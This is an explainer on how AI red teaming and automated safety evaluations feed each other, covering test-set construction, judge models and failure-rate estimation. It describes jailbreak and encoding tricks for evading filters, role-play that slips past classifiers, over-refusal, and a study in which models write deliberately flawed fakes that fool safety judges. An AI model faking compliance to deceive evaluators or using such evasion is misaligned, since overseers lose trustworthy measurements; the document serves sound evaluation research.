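# Red teaming and automated evaluations: how each informs the design of the other

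## Red teaming and automated evaluations: what each one does

In red teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make an AI model or system fail. In an automated evaluation, software runs and scores a defined set of test prompts, or prompts that a program generates, so that others can repeat the test. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use both on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn when a model gives harmful or false answers and how often. Red teamers who find a new kind of bad answer supply the idea for an automated test, and the scores from that test help red teamers decide where to look next.

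In computer security, a red team plays the attacker and tries to break into a network. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) reported from that year's DEF CON hacker conference that "AI red-teaming" had mostly narrowed to mean prompting a language model to draw out bad behaviour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of the practice, or on the criteria for assessing it.

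### One question, asked by hand and then by script

A harmless question shows the difference: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, since the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a Mastodon user put this question to four AI assistants (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral), and all four recommended walking.

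Red teamers call this a finding, meaning one documented failure. The record includes the conversation, the domain (the subject area of possible harm), the severity and the reason it counts as a failure. A person found it by asking an odd question, without a dataset. The four answers could not show whether the assistants always fail, whether different wording would prevent the failure, or how other models perform.

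In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich, whose company Opper runs a gateway to many models, used a script to put the question to 53 of them. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive", with no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). On a single try, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer. When he repeated the question ten times per model, only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single try but failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed the single try but passed six of the ten. A tester with one attempt per model would have misjudged both. The failure rate, the share of test runs in which a model gives the unwanted answer, can only be measured by repeating the question. For comparison, 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same two options chose "drive".

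Wording mattered little in *The Model Says Walk* (2026), which tried six phrasings on seven models. Six of the models preferred "walk" for every phrasing.

The script missed faulty reasoning, though. When Sonar and Sonar Pro answered "drive" on the single run, their stated reasoning was that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking therefore pollutes more than driving 50 metres. The script recorded both answers as passes, and Wunderlich noticed the problem because he read them.

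### Depth against breadth

A red team can change course in the middle of a conversation, design an input for the particular product it is testing and follow up on a strange answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this adaptability as a key advantage over benchmarks, the standard test sets that evaluators run on many models. But red teaming takes effort, and its results are hard to reproduce because they can change with the team, the instructions or the number of attack rounds. The report also warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

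An automated evaluation gives every model the same prompts, so its scores can be compared across models and over time. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST introduces its draft guidance, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every objective.

Automated evaluations rarely test for unexpected failures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by the kind of risk they test. Of these, 170 test known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training). Another 33 look for new instances of risks that researchers already anticipate, and two look for failures that nobody had foreseen.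 The sorting relied on the reviewers' judgement, but no plausible re-sorting would close the gap between 170 and two. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

Tests can miss a known kind of failure if it is rare. A model that fails once in 1,000 independent runs has about a 90% chance of passing a 100-prompt test without failing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the rate of harm above which a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is strong evidence of safety, stronger than one reproduced failure is evidence that a model is unsafe. Below that rate, no fixed benchmark of feasible size can provide such evidence. Kaur extends the bound to red teaming, where an attack method provides evidence only to the extent that it brings out failures more readily in an unsafe model than in a safe one.

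### Microsoft's case for keeping them apart

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. One of its eight lessons is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking.

Part of their argument is that a benchmark measures notions of harm that existed when it was written, while a new capability can bring a harm that no one has yet defined. For example, the team wondered how a more persuasive model could help a scammer. They got a language model to accept a scammer's goal and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, which gave them a proof of concept for a scam that could hold a spoken conversation. A list of text prompts probably wouldn't have revealed this danger, because it came from combining the model with the speech software.

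Their other argument is that the harm a mistake does depends on where the model is used. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, and a mistake about a patient does far more harm than a clumsy plot. They conclude that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess the safety of an AI system.

Bullwinkel and colleagues call red teaming and measurement complementary, and red teaming can't replace measurement. When a tester gets one harmful answer, nobody yet knows how likely the prompt is to produce it again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same. To check an image generator for gender bias, their team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand, which is a form of counting. The organisers of the DEF CON 2024 red-teaming event went further and required participants to show that an input was statistically likely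 to produce the bad output, CSET reported.

Microsoft's team had also found fully manual testing impractical as the number of products grew. It built PyRIT, open-source software that generates variations of a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. A judge model is a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. It spots hate speech well enough, but the team found it less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity and turned to specialists in those fields. The team also relied on people to assess how a chatbot responds to a user in distress.

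The paper recounts experience through five case studies and makes a good case that red teaming finds failures that benchmarks miss. It doesn't count those failures, so it can't show how many there are.

### From one finding to a cycle

The idea of growing a tester's single example into a large test predates today's chatbots. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues took it from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) and named their method CheckList. A tester writes a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" and replaces parts of it with slots for a negation, a verb of liking and a thing. Software then fills the slots with every combination from prepared word lists. Three slots with ten entries each would give 1,000 negative sentences, and the share that a model labels wrongly is its failure rate. One commercial service that classifies text as positive or negative failed 76.4% of the negation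 cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave eighteen practitioners two hours each to find faults in a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received a list of language abilities worth testing, and six received the list plus the template software.

| Help given | Tests written | Cases per test | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
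| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

The figures are averages per person, and the participants rated the severity of their own bugs. Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list, which gave people places to look. The templates multiplied the cases per test about fortyfold but added less than one bug per person, a difference too small to trust with groups of six. However, Ribeiro and colleagues note that people without templates often tested the right concept and still missed bugs because their examples varied too little.

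The Microsoft team behind another commercial sentiment service applied CheckList to its product in a separate session of about five hours. The team already added examples to its benchmarks after each bug it fixed, but it still found many bugs it hadn't known about.

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) was an early general description of the whole cycle for conversational models. Subject experts write a threat model, which states who might cause what harm to whom and how the AI system would help. They then probe the model ad hoc. As they come to understand the problem, they standardise their inputs, and a language model generates hundreds or thousands of variations. The developer applies mitigations, such as further training or a filter, to prevent the failure and tests whether they work. Anthropic had by then used the approach for national-security risks and election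 information, but the post reports no results.

The full loop runs from a threat model to hand probing, findings, a test set, scores, mitigation, a retest and then new hand probing. Different researchers have taken the car-wash failure through most of these steps without a common plan.

The threat model in this case is only an ordinary user who follows advice that cannot work. Hand probing produced the four wrong answers. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a test set for the same kind of failure. Experts wrote example prompts by hand, called seed prompts, and a language model generated more from them. Each prompt describes a task that cannot succeed and hides the obstacle among distracting numbers. One prompt, for example, has someone carrying water in a slotted spoon. Software removed near-duplicates and other models checked that the trap was still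 intact, which left 1,145 items. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them, and eight models managed less than 30%. These scores are weak evidence about everyday use because Wu and colleagues selected prompts that a strong model had already failed. They present the set as a way to expose weaknesses rather than to estimate how often they occur.

Jo had meanwhile tried a mitigation on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs per version. With no system prompt, the model never recommended driving. With a system prompt that assigned an expert role and required the model to write out the situation, task, action and result, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. Adding facts about the user and the trip raised this to 20. The first scoring script nearly hid these differences. It searched for the words "walk" and "drive" but could not classify replies that discussed both, so it gave every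 version 0%.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) retested the reasoning instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with less encouraging results. The model passed all 100 runs when the instruction stood alone. With the same instruction inside two versions of a longer production prompt, the model passed none of 20 runs with one version and six of 20 with the other. A developer with this problem would keep the question as a regression test, which checks that a repaired failure has not returned. Someone would also have to probe the long prompt by hand to find what stops the instruction from working.

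### Searching with software and counting with software

Red teaming can also be automated, with one model generating attacks on another to find ones that work. In a version Anthropic described, the developer then trains a model on the results to harden it and repeats the process to find new attacks. An automated evaluation may also use a language model, to write variations or judge answers, but its purpose is to measure the rate of failures rather than to collect examples of them. Researchers now have separate agent-based tools for the two jobs, Petri for finding failures and Bloom for measuring them.

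Treating the number of failures a search finds as a failure rate causes problems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the attack success rate, which is the failure rate when the prompts are attacks. They treat any published figure as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue, the conditions of the attack, and how the tester combines repeated tries into one result. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own accurately.

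The number of attempts alone can greatly change the attack success rate. Suppose 5% of single attempts against a model succeed. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. A paper could correctly report either number as the attack success rate for the same model.

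## Turning red-team findings into a repeatable test set

A failure rate applies only to the prompts tested, and it depends on which answers count as failures. Testers decide both when they turn a red-team finding into a test set. They record the finding, decide what the model should have done, choose seed prompts and generate variants from them. They then remove duplicates, ask specialists to check a sample, add legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones, and freeze the set under a version number.

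### Recording the finding

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs tests with outside specialists. Before a test begins, staff choose the areas to probe and ideally write a question for each about what could go wrong, for whom, and who or what would cause it. Each red teamer then writes up findings, usually in a set format. The record includes the conversation and its domain, and commonly a risk level, such as low, medium or high, with notes on how the tester chose it.

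The notes on a failure can change what the eventual test measures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early version of the company's image generator that occasionally drew suggestive pictures for ordinary requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic in a park. The notes would need to mention that the user asked for nothing sexual. Otherwise, a colleague might mistake the prompt for an attempt to get around the filters and write more prompts of that kind, even though the people at risk were users making innocent requests.

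For the domain field, a team can either fix its list of domains in advance, which makes counting easy, or read the findings first and group them afterwards, which leaves room for harms that nobody expected. When Anthropic had reviewers label a sample of attacks from a large 2022 exercise with up to two of 20 topics, they often chose "Other".

Records of this kind are relevant to the argument by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, that organisations define and report red teaming too loosely for regulators to build rules on it. They examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The exercises differed in their aims, their teams, and the time and model access that testers had. They also followed no shared standard for disclosure. Three made examples of harmful behaviour public, and only one released its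 full set of attacks. Feffer and colleagues still consider red teaming worthwhile, because every exercise exposed behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object to presenting it as a remedy for every risk, which they consider close to security theatre.

They propose a list of questions to answer in each future exercise. The table condenses it and shows how fully one could answer the questions from OpenAI's record of a single finding.

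| Question about the exercise | What a record of one finding provides |
|---|---|
| What documentation is there of the findings? | The conversation, domain, risk level and reasoning |
| Can others reproduce the result? | The prompt, but not the model version unless the form asks for it |
| Which risks did the team probe, and why those? | The domain of this finding, but no reason for choosing it |
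| Who took part, with what expertise, time and access? | Nothing |
| What level of risk is acceptable? | Nothing |
| Who must repair the failure, and how will they check the repair? | Nothing |

A fixed format therefore addresses the complaint about reporting for individual failures but does little to address the complaint about scope. Ahmad and colleagues mention several of the missing items, such as the versions tested, the areas covered and the testers' backgrounds, but only as things a developer might choose to disclose. The complaint about scope therefore still applies to any developer that chooses not to disclose them.

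Red-team attacks can be recorded in a uniform format and still cover the possible harms unevenly. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack 12 Anthropic models, and published all 38,961 attacks. Every worker wrote a short description of the plan before starting, held a conversation with the model, and rated the result from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). But about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some workers repeatedly filled in a template for insults, which let them finish more paid tasks. Nobody tried to obtain harmful code, although the models' training data included code. The common format helped Ganguli and colleagues see these gaps afterwards, but did not prevent them.

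Forms also differ between the organisations that collect findings. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the route of access (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the location, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Longpre and colleagues built their own form in response, also called FLARE-AI, which requires six fields and adds others depending on the first answers. It produces a machine-readable report that a tester can send to several organisations at once. A shared format should save work for anyone who pools findings from different teams into one test set. But each report describes a single flaw, so a team still has to decide and publish its scope separately.

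### Deciding what the model should have done

After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff work out which findings an existing policy covers and whether the model's answers violate it. If no policy applies, they must either write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. For example, red teamers testing GPT-4o, a model that can converse in speech, found that it sometimes answered by imitating the user's voice. This ability could help with fraud, but OpenAI could require the assistant to use only its preset voices without settling any question about misuse. Software can check that requirement, and OpenAI built an evaluation to detect departures from the preset voice.

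Some policies do not lead to a test of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues note that a single answer cannot always reveal a violation, and that a developer may then rely on monitoring and action against accounts. A likely example is a user who pursues a harmful goal through many innocuous requests. Such a finding belongs with the monitoring team, because a set of single prompts would miss it.

Even with a policy in place, the tester has to define exactly what counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest took theirs from earlier work or left the definition to the model that did the scoring.

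Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model did what the user asked and whether the result could cause harm, which such definitions often blur. In one of their tests, a model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. It had complied, but hardly anyone would believe the story. Their own labeling rule depended on the subject. Instructions for weapons or hacking counted as a failure even if the steps would not work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. A test set needs a rule like this for each domain to give people and judge models the same standard.

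Ganguli and colleagues had instead left "harmful" undefined and relied on the crowdworkers' judgement. After each message, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 sampled conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was low, at 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings of their own work.

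The missing definition probably explains some of this disagreement, but nobody knows how much. Wan and colleagues wrote down their rule before they labelled the answers, but only one person did the labelling, so their study cannot show how much a written rule improves agreement. People also define some harms differently. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they addressed, and 69 dealt only with risks of this kind, such as hate speech.

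### Choosing seeds and generating variants

A test set built from seed prompts reflects the habits of the red team that wrote them, so a tester has to choose the seeds with some care. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) chose seeds this way for a test of image generators. They drew on Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest for prompts that look innocuous but produce unsafe pictures. One such prompt, "Friday Prayers", produced pictures of Muslims only, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays.

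The contest collected 6,105 prompts, and removing duplicates left 3,748. Prompts about sex outnumbered those about hate by eight to one, so Quaye and colleagues took 250 prompts from each of four categories (bias, hate, sex and violence), from as many contributors as possible. The resulting 1,000 seeds include enough prompts from the rarer categories to measure failures in each. But an average over the whole set doesn't reflect how often contestants found each kind of failure, let alone how often ordinary users encounter it.

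The success of past attacks could also help a tester decide which domains deserve more seeds. In a two-page memo on its crowdworker study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic points out that red teamers rated attacks about misinformation as more successful than attacks about digital piracy. The company suggests that developers use such differences to decide where to concentrate monitoring and repairs.

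Earlier software used templates, such as CheckList's, to generate variants of human examples. By 2022 researchers were using language models to do this. Ganguli and colleagues describe an early system that started from about 5,000 human conversations and then found new attacks, including some that drew out private information. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which a language model wrote whole sets of test questions and crowdworkers checked their quality.

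Quaye and colleagues gave their models more guidance. From the notes that contestants had written about their methods, they identified seven attack strategies. These include vague wording, negation, coded language, and swapping one place or group of people for another. They then expanded each seed in three steps:

1. For each strategy, four language models write five variants each, which makes 20 candidates.
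2. Software represents the meaning of each candidate as a list of numbers, sorts the 20 into four clusters and keeps four dissimilar examples.
3. With seven strategies and four examples for each, every seed yields 28 variants.

A thousand seeds should have produced 28,000 prompts this way. The models refused to write variants of some particularly sensitive prompts, which left 27,650. The missing prompts are few, but they concern subjects that a safety test especially needs to cover.

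Three automatic classifiers judged 31%, 36% and 12% of the pictures generated from the variants unsafe, rates that Quaye and colleagues call comparable with those for the original human prompts. The number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, partly because one strategy tells the models to swap place names. NudeNet, one of the classifiers, detects nudity and would not flag a picture that stereotypes a religion, so it cannot show whether the variants of "Friday Prayers" still expose the original problem.

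Duplicate prompts distort a failure rate because one weakness is counted many times. Suppose 60 of 100 prompts are rewordings of a single request, the other 40 are all different, and a model fails only on the repeated request. Its failure rate is 60%. If the set contained each of the 41 distinct requests once, the rate would be about 2%.

Widely used datasets contain many near-duplicate prompts. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. One said that BeaverTails, which contains more than 100 supposedly harmful actions, mostly repeats the same actions in different words. Another complained that many prompts in AdvBench differ only superficially. Software that compares wording will catch some of these repeats. But two prompts with almost no words in common can be requests for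 the same thing, so someone also has to read the prompts that remain.

### Specialist checks and legitimate requests

A generated prompt can look fine but no longer ask for the harmful thing, or ask for something the policy allows. Judging this often takes knowledge of the subject. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to assess answers about weapons or drugs. Wan and colleagues similarly noticed, while labelling answers, that someone who programs can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Yet none of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science.

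Specialists can't read tens of thousands of variants, so they check a random sample, and its size limits what they can conclude. If they find no faulty prompts among 100, the true share of faulty prompts could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. In a set as large as the one Quaye and colleagues generated, 3% would be roughly 800 prompts.

A test set that contains only harmful requests has a different weakness, because a model can pass it by refusing everything. Ganguli and colleagues saw this problem with one of their safety methods, in which the model wrote 16 replies, a second model scored them for harmfulness, and the red teamer saw only the two least harmful. Models with this protection were the hardest to attack, but the researchers thought they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which models declined even to give information on buying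 a can of Coke.

Testers can deal with this by pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones that use similar words. For example, testers might pair a request for a fake news story with a teacher's request for help showing pupils how to recognise one. The model should decline to write the story and help the teacher.

Suppose a test set pairs each of 200 harmful requests with a legitimate one. A model that refuses everything fails on 0% of the harmful requests and 100% of the legitimate ones. A more discriminating model might comply with 10 harmful requests (5%) and refuse 20 legitimate ones (10%). If developers measured only the harmful requests, the model that refuses everything would look safer, and they wouldn't see that it was useless. Reporting the two rates separately also lets them see whether a repair has reduced harmful answers or merely made the model refuse more.

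OpenAI applied the same principle to the filter that detects sexual images from DALL·E 3. Successive changes raised the filter's detection rate from 73.5% to 93.9% on a benchmark labelled "alpha", apparently drawn from a trial with early users. A filter can catch more sexual images simply by blocking more images of every kind, so OpenAI also used another benchmark to track the share of harmless images flagged by mistake. That share fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

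Finally, the tester freezes the set and gives it a version number. Any later change to a prompt or rule makes a new version, because changing the test can change the score even if the model stays the same. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard set, because their labels did not match his understanding of copyright. That may have improved the set, but his results are no longer directly comparable with published HarmBench scores.

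Each version of the test set should record the policy and grading method along with the prompts. OpenAI's policies change over time, so an answer that counted as a failure last year may be acceptable now. Wan and colleagues also ask researchers to report the judge model's instructions and version, and the score above which an answer counts as harmful. With these records, someone who reruns the test can tell whether a new result reflects a change in the model or in the grading.

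### DALL·E 3 and GPT-4

Ahmad and colleagues describe two cases in which OpenAI turned red-team findings into automated tests. Open-ended red teaming of DALL·E 3 exposed gaps in its safeguards against sexually explicit images, images of self-harm and images that could spread misinformation. For selected parts of these domains, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts, using the red teamers' prompts as seeds.

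In ChatGPT, a language model turns the user's request into a detailed prompt and sends that prompt to DALL·E 3. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether the language model refused a forbidden request or rewrote it enough to satisfy the policy before sending it on, so the test did not require examining any images.

This tests only one of several safeguards. The picnic request would pass because its text breaks no rule, and only the picture is a problem. OpenAI had another evaluation for such cases, which ran harmless prompts that might produce a suggestive image and measured how many did. It also added a step that detects such an image and regenerates it while steering away from sexual content. In the released version, 0.7% of the prompts in an adversarial set still produced suggestive or borderline images. OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate beside that figure, so readers can't tell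 from it how much the fix helped.

OpenAI says it drew the prompts for its DALL·E 3 evaluations mainly from early users' requests, which showed what people really ask for, and from GPT-4, which generated synthetic prompts where natural examples were scarce. The mixture matters because red-team examples alone can give a misleading picture. OpenAI scored successive versions of its image filter by the chance that the filter would rank a random sexual image above a random harmless one. On a benchmark labelled as red-team data, the score went from 98.4% to 98.8%, so a developer using only that benchmark would have seen almost no room for improvement. On the "alpha" benchmark, the score went from 63.7% to 85.1%.

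The GPT-4 case began when red teamers discovered that the model could convert text to and from encodings such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This matters for safety because a filter that reads plain text may miss an encoded message.

OpenAI invested in evaluations in which one model encrypts or compresses a text and another tries to decode it. Rerunning the red teamers' prompts on later models would have shown only whether the models could still handle those examples. The red teamers' finding supplied the idea for a task that can take any text as input, so nobody has to expand a set of seed examples. Scoring is also simpler, because software can compare the decoded text with the original without interpreting a policy. Ahmad and colleagues use the case to illustrate the method and report no scores from it.

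### Losses in conversion

Both OpenAI cases suited automation because a script could present the task and detect a failure. Other findings lose more of their content when they are turned into a test set. Of the 22 people in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, 12 had created datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset usually also adopted its definition of harm. One of them focused on illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another participant, who built a dataset about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

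Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that such choices lead practitioners to overlook the setting in which people use a model, how they interact with it, and who they are. All the interviewees had a background in computer science. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about academic datasets than about the private ones that large developers use.

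The most visible gap is in multi-turn conversations. Nineteen of the 22 worked with single prompts, although a harmful purpose may emerge only over several turns. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research that found certain models 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English.

Storing the whole conversation solves only part of this problem. Suppose a tester got a harmful answer in the fifth turn. A script can replay the first four turns to a different model, but those turns include replies that the new model might never have given. If the script sends only the tester's messages and lets the new model reply, the later messages may no longer make sense. Agent-based tools such as Bloom avoid this by holding a fresh conversation with each model, so the exact wording varies from run to run.

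The tester's intention is also easy to lose. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card distinguishes two kinds of innocent-looking prompt by intent alone. Some users try to get a forbidden picture by naming harmless things that look like forbidden content, while others want an ordinary picture and receive a suggestive one. The system should withhold the picture from the first group and give the second an ordinary one, but someone who sees only the words of the prompt cannot tell which behaviour to expect.

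Ganguli and colleagues recorded each attacker's intention by having workers describe the attack before they began it. A test set can store that description beside the prompt. A language model that generates variants of the prompt also needs the description, because it may write variants with a different purpose if it sees the prompt alone.

Meaning can also change between places and languages. One interviewee, who was working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country was different. Another asked a model in English and Chinese whether long use of a mobile phone affects eyesight, and compared the answers. The English answer was a harsh, sarcastic warning that the user's vision would inevitably get worse. The Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Both answers were bad for opposite reasons,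 so a scoring rule written to detect the cruelty in the English answer would miss the careless reassurance in the Chinese one.

Quaye and colleagues swapped place names in prompts, which adds countries to a test set but doesn't involve anyone who knows how people there would understand the prompts. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a workflow in which such people write down the rules of their own field or community and probe the model against them, so that the policy and the test set grow together. The workflow is meant for small companies and individual developers as well as domain experts, since many of them have no separate red team. It lets the person who notices a bad answer write the rule it breaks, without having to explain the local meaning to a dataset team elsewhere.

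## Scoring the answers and estimating how often the model fails

Running a frozen test set can produce thousands of answers, and a person or program has to decide which are failures. The resulting failure rate can be wrong because the scorer misclassifies some answers, or because the prompts are only a small sample of what people might ask.

### Rules, classifiers and judge models

Scoring answers with a fixed rule takes the least compute. Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful unless the answer began with a phrase from a list of refusals, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Anyone can rerun such a rule and get the same result. But it counts a rambling or irrelevant answer as harmful if it contains no refusal. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) also found in *HarmBench* that the permitted answer length could change attack success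 rates by up to 30% under such phrase matching.

Rules work better when the failure has a fixed form. To test for copyright violations, Mazeika and colleagues compare hashes (digital fingerprints) of the answer with hashes of the protected text. They can publish the hashes without publishing the text.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort answers into harmful and harmless. Some researchers used classifiers built to detect toxic language. These suit the job badly because they can miss politely worded instructions for a weapon and flag an insulting answer that contains no instructions.

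For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues instead trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, to decide whether an answer carries out a particular harmful behaviour. The benchmark has 510 such behaviours: 200 "standard" requests that need no other material, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a background text and 110 that come with an image. At the time, researchers were using at least nine test setups, so nobody could compare their results. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models under one setup. They found that no attack worked on every model, but every model failed against at least one. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the behaviours and the classifier.

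HarmBench counts an answer as a failure if the model clearly tried to carry out the behaviour, even if, for example, its malicious code would not run. This is a sensible rule for testing whether a model refuses, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. It is less useful for measuring how much harm the answers could do.

A judge model with written criteria can also assess usefulness. The judge in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers on how convincing and specific they are. Earlier scoring methods had greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human ratings. One reason was that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make it less capable, so it complied but gave a useless answer.

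A judge also needs enough knowledge to recognise a useless answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models by telling them to answer harmful requests with text that looked dangerous but contained deliberate flaws, then scored the fakes with eight common classifiers and judges. More capable models wrote fakes that scored as more harmful, and even the two judges designed to separate compliance from accuracy could not tell the fakes from real harmful answers. The LlamaGuard classifier did best, probably because it also misses many answers that really are harmful.

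When given the options of refusing, complying or faking an answer, many models often chose to fake, although GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. Listing faking as an option may have led models to choose it more often than they would in ordinary use. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations detected the fakes, but using them requires access to the model's internals.

### Checking judges against people

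Mu tested six scoring methods on two sets of answers that people had already labelled, using the same judge model for the five methods that needed one. One of the six, JADES, splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. On a set of 400 answers, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT's judge and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier. JailbreakBench, which asks the judge for a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse. The same team created JADES and the 400-answer set, but JADES also came first on the other set.

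Overall agreement can make a scorer look better than it is when failures are rare. The other set had 330 answers, of which people had labelled only 73 as successful attacks, so a scorer that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, about 30 of them wrongly.

The style of an answer can matter as much as the scoring method. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. A human annotator gave the rewritten answers the same labels at least 99% of the time. Four trained safety classifiers were less consistent when the answers became stories:

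| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With 50 harmful answers, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. However, HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more harmful answers because they read like stories. If a red teamer discovers that role-play gets past a model's safety training, the automated test could therefore fail to show it.

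*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compared the verdicts of four safety judges with human labels for 6,642 answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Polling several judges didn't solve the problem, because for some behaviours nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

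The way the researchers chose the answers probably explains much of this. To save labelling work, they kept only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to score, so the judges would look more accurate on the full set of answers. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the flagged answers people found harmful. Its counts give 22%, but the percentage printed beside them is 78%. The paper is good evidence that judges score borderline answers poorly, but it is a weak basis for estimating how far off a typical published failure rate is.

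It also describes how false alarms can inflate the success rate of attacks that make many attempts and keep the answer a judge rates most harmful, since each attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour instead of stopping at one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) advises against using the same judge to guide an attack and to score it.

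Newer judge models agree with people fairly often. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety decisions on 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7%. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had the easier task of comparing each answer with a summary of the expected unsafe one, and it agreed with two annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 examples. But it returned no label for 5% of the 6,920 answers, which the researchers counted as not matching the unsafe answer. If all of these did match, the true rate would be five percentage points higher than reported.

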